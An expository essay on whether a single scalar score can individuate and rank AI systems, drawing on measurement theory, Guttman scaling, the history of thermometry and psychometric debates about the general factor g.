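# Can One Number Identify and Rank AI Systems?

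## What it would take for one number to identify and rank AI systems

AI capability is what an AI system can do, such as answer questions, write programs, prove theorems, or carry out long jobs on a computer. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they often reduce the results to a scalar measure, a single number for each system. This number may be a percentage of tasks solved, a rating computed from head-to-head contests, or an index that combines many benchmarks. People then speak of this number much as they speak of temperature, as a quantity that one system has more of than another.

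The comparison with temperature conflates three claims. The first is that the number individuates systems, meaning it determines which are the same system and which are different ones. The second is that the number measures an intrinsic property, a property a thing has in itself, whatever surrounds it. The third is that the number ranks systems, so that a higher number means a more capable system. Temperature does not individuate things. A cup of tea and a swimming pool can both be at 30 °C without being the same thing, and tea that cools to 20 °C is still the same tea.

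### Numbering systems is easy

Giving different systems different numbers requires no measurement. Anyone can list a finite set of systems and number each one by its position. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) uses the example of numbering football players. The only rule is that each player has one number and no two players share it. The numbers would identify the players just as well if any two were swapped before the season started. Serial numbers for AI models would likewise identify each model uniquely without giving any information about what it can do.

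A number can also encode a lot of information about performance without measuring it. Suppose four tasks are each scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the four digits are read as a binary number. Pass, fail, pass, pass becomes 1011, which is 11. Any system's four results can be recovered from its number. But a system that passes only the first task gets 1000, which is 8, while a system that passes only the other three gets 0111, which is 7, so the system with the higher number did worse on three of the four tasks.

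So the substantive claim is that the number determines how well a system does on every task of interest, and that a system with a higher number never does worse on any of them. Serial numbers and binary codes don't meet this requirement.

### Intrinsic properties do not individuate either

The usual example of an intrinsic property is mass, as opposed to weight, which depends on what else is nearby. Of the philosopher David Lewis's characterisations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002), the most useful here is that any perfect duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, so even a full list of those properties cannot distinguish the two. Philosophers call such duplicates qualitatively identical but numerically distinct, as in *Intrinsic properties defined*. Two copies of one trained model on two identical machines are numerically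 distinct, but any number that describes only their intrinsic properties must be the same for both.

A system's position in a ranking is extrinsic. When a competitor releases a stronger model, the old leader drops to second place without itself changing. The philosopher Peter Geach called this "mere Cambridge change". The standard example is Xanthippe, who became a widow the moment Socrates died, wherever she was.

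It is harder to say whether capability is intrinsic. Capability looks like a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, and a system can presumably have a capability that nobody is testing. But the conditions are part of the definition. If a model solves a problem only when it has a calculator, whether the ability is intrinsic depends on whether the calculator is part of the system, which requires a prior view of what the system is.

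### When every task gives the same order

Ranking is where the real work lies. Take three systems and four tasks.

| System | Add a column of figures | Translate a letter | Repair a software bug | Prove a new lemma | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| C | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |

No two tasks here rank any pair of systems in opposite orders. All three systems tie on addition and on the lemma, B and C do better than A on translation, and C does better than the other two on the bug. Given the order of the tasks, the total in the last column therefore shows which ones a system passed. A total of 2 can only mean that the system added the figures, translated the letter and failed the rest.

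This pattern is called a Guttman scale, after the sociologist Louis Guttman, who described it in a 1944 article. In a passage of that article reprinted as Guttman (1998), *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal*, he called the pattern "necessary and sufficient" for a set of yes-or-no items to depend on a single quantitative variable. One system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. If a single number determines all the results, and a higher number never means a worse result, then for any two systems, either one dominates the other or their results are identical. Conversely, if this holds for every pair of systems, the total number of tasks a system passes can serve as the single number, because a dominating system has a higher total and only systems with identical results have equal totals. The same reasoning applies to graded scores such as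 percentages. The strict condition for ranking systems by one number is therefore that every task puts them in the same order, with ties allowed.

Requiring results to form a Guttman scale is a strict condition. Four pass-or-fail tasks can produce sixteen patterns of results, and a Guttman scale permits only five of them. With twenty tasks, it permits twenty-one out of more than a million.

Suppose one cell changes, so that A, the weakest system, now proves the lemma. Its total rises to 2, level with B, though the two have different abilities. A now beats C at the lemma while C beats A at translation and at the bug, so neither dominates the other. Counting passes still puts C first, but the order now depends on counting every task equally. If the lemma is worth four points and the other tasks one each, A has 5, C has 3 and B has 2. If the lemma is worth one and a half points, A falls between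 C and B, and if it is worth half a point, A comes last. C stays above B under any positive weights, because C still dominates B.

A rule of this kind, which turns standings on several dimensions into one overall ranking, is an aggregation function. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that rules for combining rankings cannot meet certain modest-looking demands all at once. The rule does produce a complete ordering, a consistent ranking in which every pair is either ordered or tied. The results alone determine that ordering in the original table, but in the altered table they determine only part of it and the weights determine the rest.

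Guttman measured how closely a table fits the pattern as one minus the share of entries that break it. If we count errors as the fewest cells we would have to change, the altered table has one error in twelve and scores about 0.92. Despite this high score, we can't tell from the data whether A or C is more capable. A test designer could restore a perfect scale by dropping the lemma, but that scale would hold only for the three remaining tasks.

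Perrier (2025) states the same requirement in general terms in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out a programme for putting AI evaluation on the same footing as other measuring sciences. Measuring capability means assigning numbers to systems so that the numbers mirror the relation "is at least as capable as". This is possible only if the relation is transitive (if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C) and complete (of any two systems, at least one is at least as capable as the other). Perrier doubts that the relation is complete. Since a system may excel at some tasks and lag at others, he writes, a single linear scale for capability "might not exist". The paper has no data on how often this happens, and the answer surely varies with the systems and tasks chosen.

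If a single scale fails, a system can instead be described by a capability profile, which gives a separate number for each kind of ability. Systems may still rank in the same order on every ability. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports estimates for several current systems on eight dimensions, including language and action planning. The estimated profiles are broadly similar in shape but differ in overall level. If they were exactly parallel, dominance would order the systems and one number would be enough. Profiles that are only broadly similar can still cross, as those of A and C do.

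### The version that allows for chance

The same model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, so a single upset in a table of results could be luck. Statisticians therefore apply the condition to probabilities of success rather than to individual results. They assume a latent variable, which nobody observes directly and which they infer from a pattern of scores, and they require that the chance of success on each task never falls as that variable rises. A system with a higher value is then at least as likely to succeed at every task as a system with a lower one, although it will sometimes lose. If A proves the lemma in 90 attempts out of 100 and C in only 10, luck is no longer a serious explanation for the difference.

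The other requirement is that the tasks be independent of one another once capability is fixed. In symbols, with θ for capability and X₁ to Xₙ for the results on n tasks,

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | θ) = P(X₁ | θ) × … × P(Xₙ | θ).

Suppose half of a group of systems are weak and pass any task with probability 0.2, while the other half are strong and pass with probability 0.8. Across the whole group, each task has a pass rate of 50%. If the results on two tasks were unrelated, 25% of systems would pass both, but the actual share is 34%, because a system that passes one task is more likely to be strong. Among the strong systems alone, 64% pass both, which is exactly the 0.8 × 0.8 expected from unrelated results, so capability accounts for the whole connection between the tasks. If both tasks were in Finnish, failure at one would predict failure at the other even among equally strong systems, and the model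 would need to include a second ability.

Without the rule that more capability never hurts, independence would be easy to satisfy. θ could be the binary code from earlier, which fixes every result and so leaves nothing for one task to reveal about another. Together, the two requirements are testable. Holland and Rosenbaum (1986) proved in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models* that all models of this kind imply a form of positive dependence among the tasks. If success at one task reliably goes with failure at another across a population of systems, no such model fits, whatever curves the modeller draws. Positive correlations don't prove that one number is enough, since two distinct abilities that tend to rise together would also produce them.

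*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a latent, monotonic property (more is better) that explains and predicts success across tasks. It contrasts capabilities with propensities, which are tendencies a system can have too much or too little of. Caution would be a propensity, so a number could measure it accurately and still not rank systems from worse to better. The definition leaves open whether there is one capability behind all tasks or several.

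### How much the number means

Even if one number can rank AI systems, the differences between the numbers, or their ratios, may not mean anything. To decide this, Stevens asked which changes to the numbers leave the claims made with them true.

Temperature is the standard example. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, one multiplies by 9/5 and adds 32. This keeps equal steps equal, so the steps from 10 to 20 °C and from 20 to 30 °C are both 18 degrees in Fahrenheit, but it changes ratios. Eran Tal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, warns that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In Fahrenheit, the same objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6. On the Kelvin scale, whose zero is not arbitrary, they are at about 333 and 303, so the hotter one's temperature is about 10% higher.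 Celsius is an interval scale and Kelvin a ratio scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so one can replace them with any others in the same order. Perrier applies this classification to AI.

| Scale | Changes that leave its claims true | What carries meaning | Perrier's example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | same or different | type of model architecture |
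| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | order | rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | multiply by a positive number, add a constant | order and differences | a capability score inferred from a statistical model of test items |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive number | order, differences and ratios | training time, energy use, parameter count |

The football numbers are on the nominal row, so a number can individuate without even being on a scale that has an order.

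Perrier's strict placing of leaderboards seems justified even for the many that list percentages, because a percentage can show the order of systems by capability but little else. A system that solves 80% of tasks solves twice as many as one that solves 40%, but that ratio depends on which tasks are included. If the benchmark has 100 tasks and its makers add another 100 that both systems can do, the scores become 90% and 70%. Neither system has changed, and the order is the same, but the ratio has shrunk from 2 to about 1.3 and the gap has halved.

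Averaging ordinal scores can produce a ranking that depends on which numbers are used to represent the order. If one system scores 4 and 4 on two ordinal scales and another scores 1 and 6, their means are 4 and 3.5, and the first system ranks higher. Squaring every score preserves the order on each scale, which is the only information an ordinal scale contains, but the means become 16 and 18.5, and the second system ranks higher. Stevens knew that psychologists routinely averaged ordinal scores, often with useful results. He did not want to ban the practice, but he asked for caution about the conclusions.

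There is also some reason to doubt the interval row. Perrier calls its capability score hypothetical, and the score's equal steps come from the curve the modeller assumes between capability and the chance of success. If the modeller stretches the top of the capability scale and adjusts the curve to match, the model predicts exactly the same results with different gaps between systems, so the data alone can't show which version is right.

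Some researchers want scales that measure more than order. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that researchers could in principle build scales of cognitive ability as they built temperature scales, from familiar reference points such as the freezing and boiling points of water. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) goes further and aims for ratio scales, on which zero means that a task demands none of the ability in question. Its rubrics have levels from 0 to 5 but describe only their order. The paper justifies treating the levels as more than ordinal partly by the scales' design and partly by the custom of reading ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales. A meaningful zero is an advantage over Celsius, but someone still has to show that the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as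 the step from 4 to 5, because the custom doesn't establish this.

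## Temperature: how it came to be a single measurable quantity

Scientists took more than two centuries to turn temperature into a single measurable quantity, a history that Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). For most of that time, nobody could check a thermometer against the temperature itself, because the only numbers anyone had for temperature came from thermometers. People who build capability scores for AI have much the same problem.

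### Thermoscopes and felt warmth

A thermoscope is a thermometer without numbered degrees. In the early ones, air in a glass bulb expanded as it warmed and moved a column of liquid along a tube. The physician Santorio made the first written mention of the device in 1612, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Thermometer & the Scientific Revolution*. Air pressure also moved the column, so a change in the weather could alter the reading even when the temperature stayed the same. Even a thermoscope unaffected by air pressure could only rank things from coldest to hottest.

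People first trusted thermoscopes because the readings mostly agreed with touch, but they soon found cases where the two disagreed. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, collects early examples. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used a thermoscope to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, although it feels colder in summer. In 1710 an experimenter blew air at a thermometer with a bellows and found that the reading did not change, though moving air feels cool on the skin. A block of metal and a block of wood left outside overnight have the same temperature in the morning, but the metal feels colder.

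This raises the question of how an instrument can correct the sense that people used to check it. Chang answers that a new standard has to agree with the old one well enough, but doesn't have to agree in every case. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then moves both to lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives one reading for the lukewarm water, and people accept that reading.

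Norsen thinks the sensations didn't need correcting. How warm a thing feels depends on its temperature, its material, its texture, the movement of the air and the state of the hand. The thermoscope isolated one of these factors, and people formed the concept of temperature by working out why its readings differed from their sensations. His account seems to fit the metal and the wood better, since the hand loses heat faster to the metal. On either account, scientists ended up measuring a slightly different quantity from the one they had set out to measure.

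### Making fixed points

A thermometer maker needs fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature, to put comparable numbers on a thermometer. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, lists more than twenty proposed fixed points, including a candle flame, melting butter, deep cellars, the first night frost, and the hottest water a hand can endure.

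Nobody could prove that any of these was fixed without a thermometer that already worked. A thermoscope, which shows changes in temperature but has no numerical scale, partly solved this problem. If the column returns to the same mark whenever the thermoscope is in melting ice, melting ice is a good candidate for a fixed point.

Boiling water was a poor fixed point for thermometers because its temperature varies with the conditions. In 1776, when even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, the Royal Society set up a committee to investigate. Air pressure explained part of the spread. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc found another cause in the air dissolved in the water, and spent four weeks shaking a flask to drive it out. The airless water then reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively, according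 to Granados Mateo (2026) in *How scientists made temperature measurable*. The vessel also affected the boiling point. In 1812, the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.232 °C in glass and at 100.000 °C in metal, and that adding iron filings to the glass vessel lowered the boiling point there to 100.000 °C.

Henry Cavendish recommended that makers hold the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. In 1842 François Marcet found that even when water boiled at over 105 °C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100. Around 1880 John Aitken discovered that steam's temperature is steady partly because ordinary air is full of dust. Without dust, steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature and remain steam. Chang concludes that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured." For the steam point, this meant finding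 out which pressures, vessels and impurities keep it steady, and writing those conditions into the standard.

### Thermometers that agree at two points

Suppose a maker has three thermometers, one filled with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water. The maker marks 0 on each in melting ice and 100 in steam, then divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* reproduces a table from Chang's book that shows their readings in the same surroundings.

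| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three thermometers put these five situations in the same order, but they disagree about the distances. By the mercury thermometer, the step from the second row to the third is as large as the step from the third to the fourth. By the alcohol thermometer the two steps are 22 and 26 degrees, and by the water thermometer they are 21 and 31. A water thermometer can also get the order wrong, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C. *Thermometer*, an old dictionary entry, records the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff, or Wolfius, that so-called thermometers were really only thermoscopes. These disagreements give his view some support.

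Chang calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement, from the Greek word for law. A scientist cannot observe a quantity X, here temperature, directly, and so infers it from something observable, Y, such as the length of a mercury column. The inference requires a law, X = f(Y). To find f by experiment, the scientist would have to compare values of Y with values of X, but can get values of X only by using f. The curve that statisticians assume between a system's capability and its chance of success presents the same problem, because they can get values of capability only by using the curve.

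De Luc tried to calculate a true temperature instead of reading it from a thermometer. He reasoned that if he mixed equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, the true temperature of the mixture must lie halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he declared mercury the best liquid for thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixture should be hotter than De Luc's figure, and René-Just Haüy's implied that it should be colder. They could not test De Luc's assumption without a thermometer they already trusted.

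In work published in 1847, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked whether thermometers of one type agree with each other when their maker varies something that should not matter, without trying to show which thermometer gave the true temperature. This kind of agreement is called comparability. It rests on the principle, which Chang calls single value, that a real physical property has no more than one value in a given situation.

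Regnault found that mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed with each other. When an air thermometer read 150 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal and one made of ordinary glass differed by 0.6 degrees. At 350 °C they differed by 6.5 degrees, reading 360.5 and 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled with air of different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 °C. Some thermometers filled with other gases did not match the air thermometer. One that NYU's slides label a sulfuric acid thermometer read almost 3 degrees lower near 320 °C.

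This test assumes almost nothing about heat, which is its strength, but it shows only whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers would have passed if every maker had used the same glass. Several types could also pass and still disagree with one another, and then the test would give no reason to choose between them. Air thermometers did better than their rivals, but Regnault never showed that air expands in proportion to temperature.

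### Kelvin's definition

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, found a definition that does not mention any substance. It uses an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat from a hot reservoir, turns some of it into work, and passes the rest to a cold reservoir. An engine is reversible if it could run backwards through the same steps. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had proved that no engine working between two given reservoirs is more efficient than a reversible one. It follows that all reversible engines between those reservoirs are equally efficient, whether they contain steam, air or anything else. The ratio of the heat taken in, Q₁, to the heat passed on, Q₂, therefore depends only on the two reservoirs, and Kelvin's scale makes it the ratio of their temperatures:

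T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

If a reversible engine takes 400 joules of heat from a hot reservoir, does 100 joules of work and passes 300 joules to a cold reservoir, the hot reservoir is at 4/3 the temperature of the cold one. Completing the scale requires choosing one number. *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?* (Skow, 2011) describes the convention of assigning 273.16 K to water at its triple point, where ice, liquid and vapour coexist. In 2019 the International System of Units replaced that convention with a fixed value for the Boltzmann constant, which links temperature to energy.

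Nobody can build a perfectly reversible engine, so the definition alone gave no practical way to measure temperature. Thomson had also based his first version on Carnot's theory of heat, and he revised it after James Joule's research on how heat and work convert into each other. Joule and Thomson's experiments on real gases then helped connect the abstract scale to gas thermometers.

Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from an unproven standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the original. People judged temperature by touch before they had thermoscopes, and thermoscopes then helped to identify the fixed points of the first numerical thermometers.

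The freezing point of mercury shows how this works at temperatures where existing instruments are unreliable. Cavendish's experiment to determine it had to assume that mercury contracts regularly down to its freezing point. Later, Claude Pouillet measured low temperatures with an air thermometer, an electrical thermocouple and alcohol thermometers. None had a secure foundation in that range, but all put the freezing point near −40 °C, close to the modern value of about −38.8 °C. Such different instruments would be unlikely to agree unless they were measuring the same thing, though they could in principle share an error. According to NYU's slides, Chang makes a similar observation about the critics of Josiah Wedgwood, the potter who measured furnace heat by the shrinkage of clay. The critics' standards were as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and the main strength of those standards was that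 they agreed with each other.

### Equality and order without numbers

Thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, also defines what it means for two bodies to have the same temperature, without relying on a thermometer. Two bodies are in thermal equilibrium if nothing changes when they are put in contact so that heat can pass between them. Under the zeroth law of thermodynamics, thermal equilibrium is an equivalence relation. This means that every body in a settled state is in equilibrium with itself, that if A is in equilibrium with B then B is with A, and that if A is in equilibrium with B and B with C, then A is with C.

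The last condition, transitivity, is the only one that could have turned out false, and many similar relations lack it. Two towns can each be within ten kilometres of a third but fifteen kilometres from each other, so there is no way to label towns so that two share a label exactly when they are within ten kilometres of each other. An equivalence relation always allows such a labelling. It divides bodies into classes that do not overlap, and two bodies are in equilibrium exactly when they belong to the same class. Each class can have its own label, which is its temperature.

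The zeroth law also makes thermometers useful. If a thermometer settles at the same mark in a cup of tea and in a bath, the tea and the bath are in equilibrium with each other, although they have never touched.

The labels still need an order, and the direction of heat flow supplies it. When two bodies that are not in equilibrium touch, heat passes from one to the other, and the one that loses heat is the hotter. This gives a ranking only if the flow cannot go round in a circle. Suppose that heat passed unaided from A to B, from B to C, and from C to A. Let some heat pass from A to B and the same amount from B to C. B is then unchanged, and the only result is that heat has moved from A to C, which is hotter than A because heat passes unaided from C to A. This is impossible under Rudolf Clausius's version of the second law of thermodynamics, by which no cyclical process can have as its sole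 result the transfer of heat from a colder body to a hotter one.

So far this gives only an order. Skow argues that classical thermodynamics gives only weak reasons to believe that the sizes of temperature differences are real. His main example is a scale that replaces each Kelvin temperature T with −1/T. Bodies keep their order, but 200, 300 and 400 K become about −0.0050, −0.0033 and −0.0025, so the step from 200 to 300 is now twice the step from 300 to 400. This scale works just as well as Kelvin's for defining entropy, the central quantity of the second law, except that one multiplies heat by temperature instead of dividing.

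Skow finds the strong reason in statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the behaviour of very many particles. There, the entropy S of a body is a constant times the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements compatible with its overall condition. With E for the body's energy, its temperature is given by

1/T = ∂S/∂E,

with external conditions such as volume held fixed. When one joule passes from a large body at 400 K to another at 300 K, the hot body loses 1/400 of a unit of entropy and the cold one gains 1/300, so the total rises. The same formula that gives temperature its numbers also explains why heat flows the way it does. Entropy and energy have real ratios, Skow argues, so temperature has them too. No theory of this kind stands behind an AI capability score.

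### Same temperature, different bodies

Temperature still does not identify individual bodies. Two cups of water at 300 K belong to the same class, and a cup that cools to 290 K moves to another class but remains the same cup.

Temperature alone does not determine the state of a gas. For an ideal gas, pressure P, volume V, number of molecules N and temperature T obey PV = NkT, where k is the Boltzmann constant. For a fixed amount of gas at 300 K, the law fixes only the product of pressure and volume, so the gas may fill one litre at one atmosphere or half a litre at two. To know which, one must also measure its pressure or volume.

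Some bodies have no single temperature. If one end of an iron bar is in a fire and the other is in ice, a thermometer gives a different reading at each place along it. The average of these readings does not work as the bar's temperature, because a block at that average would gain heat at one end of the bar and lose it at the other, so the bar as a whole is neither hotter nor colder than the block. The zeroth law applies to bodies that are already in internal equilibrium. For an AI system that is strong at some tasks and weak at others, one can similarly ask whether its average describes anything that behaves as one quantity.

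### What the history suggests for the mind

Psychologists have long argued about whether mental attributes can be quantities or only allow comparisons of more and less, and some philosophers of psychology find this history encouraging. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, argues that temperature, too, began as a qualitative concept, and that Joseph Black's work of around 1760 made it possible to tell thermometers from thermoscopes. Black helped to separate temperature from heat, so that one can ask whether equal steps on a thermometer take equal amounts of heat. Sherry holds that temperature is a better guide than the models of formal measurement theory to whether mental attributes are quantitative. Bringmann and Eronen (2016), in *Heating up the measurement debate*, likewise use temperature to show parallels between psychological and physical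 measurement that they say psychologists have largely overlooked.

*The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* attributes psychology's slow progress partly to a failure to address the problem that thermometer makers faced, which was how to link an unobservable quantity to observable ones.

Markus Eronen has become more doubtful about physics-style measurement of the mind. *Causal complexity and psychological measurement* (Eronen, 2024) starts from a condition he expects both sides to accept, that a reading is a valid measure of an attribute only if the attribute causes the reading. A thermometer meets this condition because changes in temperature cause changes in the column. His counterexample is "impaired concentration", a symptom that psychologists measure with questionnaires. Patients use the phrase to mean a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or drifting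 off topic. If these are three different things with different causes and effects, no single attribute called impaired concentration produces the answers. Eronen calls measurement in physics "hard" and measurement by questionnaire or mental test "soft". Soft measurement can still be useful for prediction, much as a barometer predicts storms without causing them.

This objection is serious, but a concept that splits into parts can sometimes still yield a measurable quantity. Felt warmth split in the same way, and one of its parts became temperature. This was possible because experimenters could vary one part while holding the others fixed, for example by comparing two glasses of water instead of water and metal. Psychologists can rarely do this with a mind. It is easier in some ways for AI researchers, who can copy a model and run it again from the same starting point. But further training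 usually changes many abilities at once, so it is not clear that they can vary one capability without changing the rest.

### Four tests for a capability score

The history suggests four tests for any number that claims to measure capability as thermometers measure temperature.

One check is whether different instruments agree. Regnault varied the glass and the density of the air in his thermometers, which should not have mattered, and checked whether the readings changed. A tester of AI systems can likewise reword the questions, or draw new tasks from the same field, and check whether the scores change. Tests by different makers should also rank the same systems in the same order. If the gaps between scores are meant to be meaningful, the tests should agree on those too.

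A single measurable quantity also needs an equality relation that does not depend on the test. Two bodies have the same temperature if no heat passes between them when they are in contact, and this would be true even if nobody had ever made a thermometer. For AI systems, "equally capable" has to mean more than "has the same score on this benchmark". The relation also has to be transitive, or no single label can represent it.

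A law should also link the number to other quantities. Temperature in kelvins helps predict the pressure of a gas and the maximum efficiency of an engine. A capability score should likewise predict something besides the results used to calculate it, by a formula that also holds for new systems. Without such a law, a score could still rank systems, as a thermoscope ranks bodies, but there would be little reason to trust the size of the differences between scores.

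Finally, the scale needs external fixed points. Anyone with the right vessel and a barometer can reproduce the steam point without seeing the original thermometer. An AI scale would need reference points that other researchers can reproduce and that stay fixed when new models and tests come out. Without them, a rise in scores from one year to the next could come from better systems or a change in the scale.

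## General intelligence in people and a general factor in language models

Psychologists have described mental ability with a single number for more than a century because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that seem unrelated. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904. Researchers have since found the same pattern in language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text. They disagree about the cause, both in people and in models.

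### From correlations to a general factor

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 when they rise together in a perfectly straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 when one falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between different mental tests in people is about 0.45 to 0.50. When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, psychologists call this a positive manifold.

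Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, a latent variable that accounts for the positive correlations among many different tests. He called it g. In the simplest version of the theory, a person's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ.

Both xᵢ and g have mean 0 and variance 1. The test's loading, λᵢ, measures how strongly the score depends on g. The term eᵢ covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck and skills that only this test requires. If the tests have only g in common, the correlation between any two of them equals the product of their loadings.

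Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for memory. Vocabulary and arithmetic then correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.42. Factor analysis works backward from the correlations to the loadings. The square of the vocabulary loading is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8.

Four tests can also be enough to show that the theory is wrong, because one factor has to explain six correlations with only four loadings. You can split four tests into two pairs in three ways. If one factor is enough, multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives the same result for every split. In the example, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. If real correlations break this rule by more than chance allows, the tests have something in common besides g.

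The average of the squared loadings is the share of the differences in scores that g accounts for, about 44% here. Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50% as typical for people. Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most. It does not separate out the part of each score that is specific to one test, so its percentages tend to be higher.

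*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the evidence for g. The positive manifold appears across many populations and sets of tests, and the general factors from different sets correlate above 0.95. General factor scores also help predict school results, job performance and health. This agreement between independent instruments is the kind of evidence that helped to establish temperature. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a single thing in the mind that causes the scores to correlate. The evidence for psychometric g is very strong, but it does not settle whether psychological g exists.

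### The same correlations without a single quantity

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even when no general ability exists. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, later called bonds, and that each test uses a sample of them. Two tests then correlate because their samples share some bonds.

A version with six bonds is enough to show how this works.

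| Test | Bonds it uses |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | a, b, c |
| Arithmetic | a, d, e |
| Puzzles | b, d, f |
| Memory | c, e, f |

Each person has each bond with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A person's score on a test is the number of that test's bonds they have. Any two tests share exactly one of their three bonds, so every correlation is 1/3. No bond affects more than two tests, yet a single factor with a loading of about 0.58 on every test reproduces all six correlations perfectly. That factor accounts for a third of the variance, and the first principal component accounts for half.

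The total score in this example measures how many bonds a person has, since it is always twice that number, but it does not determine the person's score on each test. Someone with bonds a, b and c and someone with d, e and f both have a total of 6, but the first scores 3 on vocabulary and 1 on each of the other tests, while the second scores 0 on vocabulary and 2 on each of the others.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, the mutualism model. In it, abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation of arithmetic, for example, and practice at reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. Each ability xᵢ has its own limit Kᵢ, which depends on things like genes and schooling, and the limits are independent of each other. Once growth stops, each ability has settled at

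xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other abilities and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i.

If two abilities each have a limit of 10, and each adds a quarter of its own level to the other, both end at about 13.3. If a person's first limit is 14 instead, the first ability ends at 17.6 and the second rises to 14.4, although its own limit is still 10. If the two limits vary equally and independently across a population, the abilities correlate at about 0.47, close to the average for real mental tests.

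These theories predict different patterns of improvement. If g is a single cause, whatever raises it improves scores on all four tests. In Thomson's example, teaching someone bond a improves only vocabulary and arithmetic. In the mutualism model, an improvement in one ability spreads to the others over time. We can't tell these theories apart using correlations measured at one time, so a positive manifold is weak evidence for any one of them.

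### Whether ability is a quantity at all

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell objects to an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that mental abilities are quantities. In his view, an attribute is a quantity only if its degrees have an additive structure, as lengths do, so that one difference can be exactly twice another. Whether mental abilities have this structure is an empirical question. Michell has argued since the 1990s that researchers in psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, assume that they do without testing it. For example, the equation for g multiplies g by a loading and adds another term, though no one has shown that g is a quantity.

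Duncan Luce and John Tukey's theory of conjoint measurement, published in 1964, suggests a test that uses only order. Suppose a person's chance of solving a problem depends only on ability minus difficulty. Anna solves problem 2 more often than Ben solves problem 1, and Ben solves problem 3 more often than Carl solves problem 2. Adding these two inequalities shows that Anna must solve problem 3 more often than Carl solves problem 1. If she doesn't, ability and difficulty do not combine by subtraction. If an attribute has only an order, the pattern may not hold.

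Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied to Michell in 2004. They argued that the models of modern test theory assume that ability is a quantity, so psychologists test this assumption, along with the models' others, whenever they check how well a model fits. This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody tests the assumption, but a less convincing defence of equal steps, because a stretched scale can fit equally well. Michell's objection matters less for ranking.

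### Differences between people and what is inside them

Borsboom also points out that factor analysis starts from differences between people, so the general factor it finds is a dimension along which people differ. It does not follow that the factor exists inside any one person, or that one person's abilities rise and fall together from day to day.

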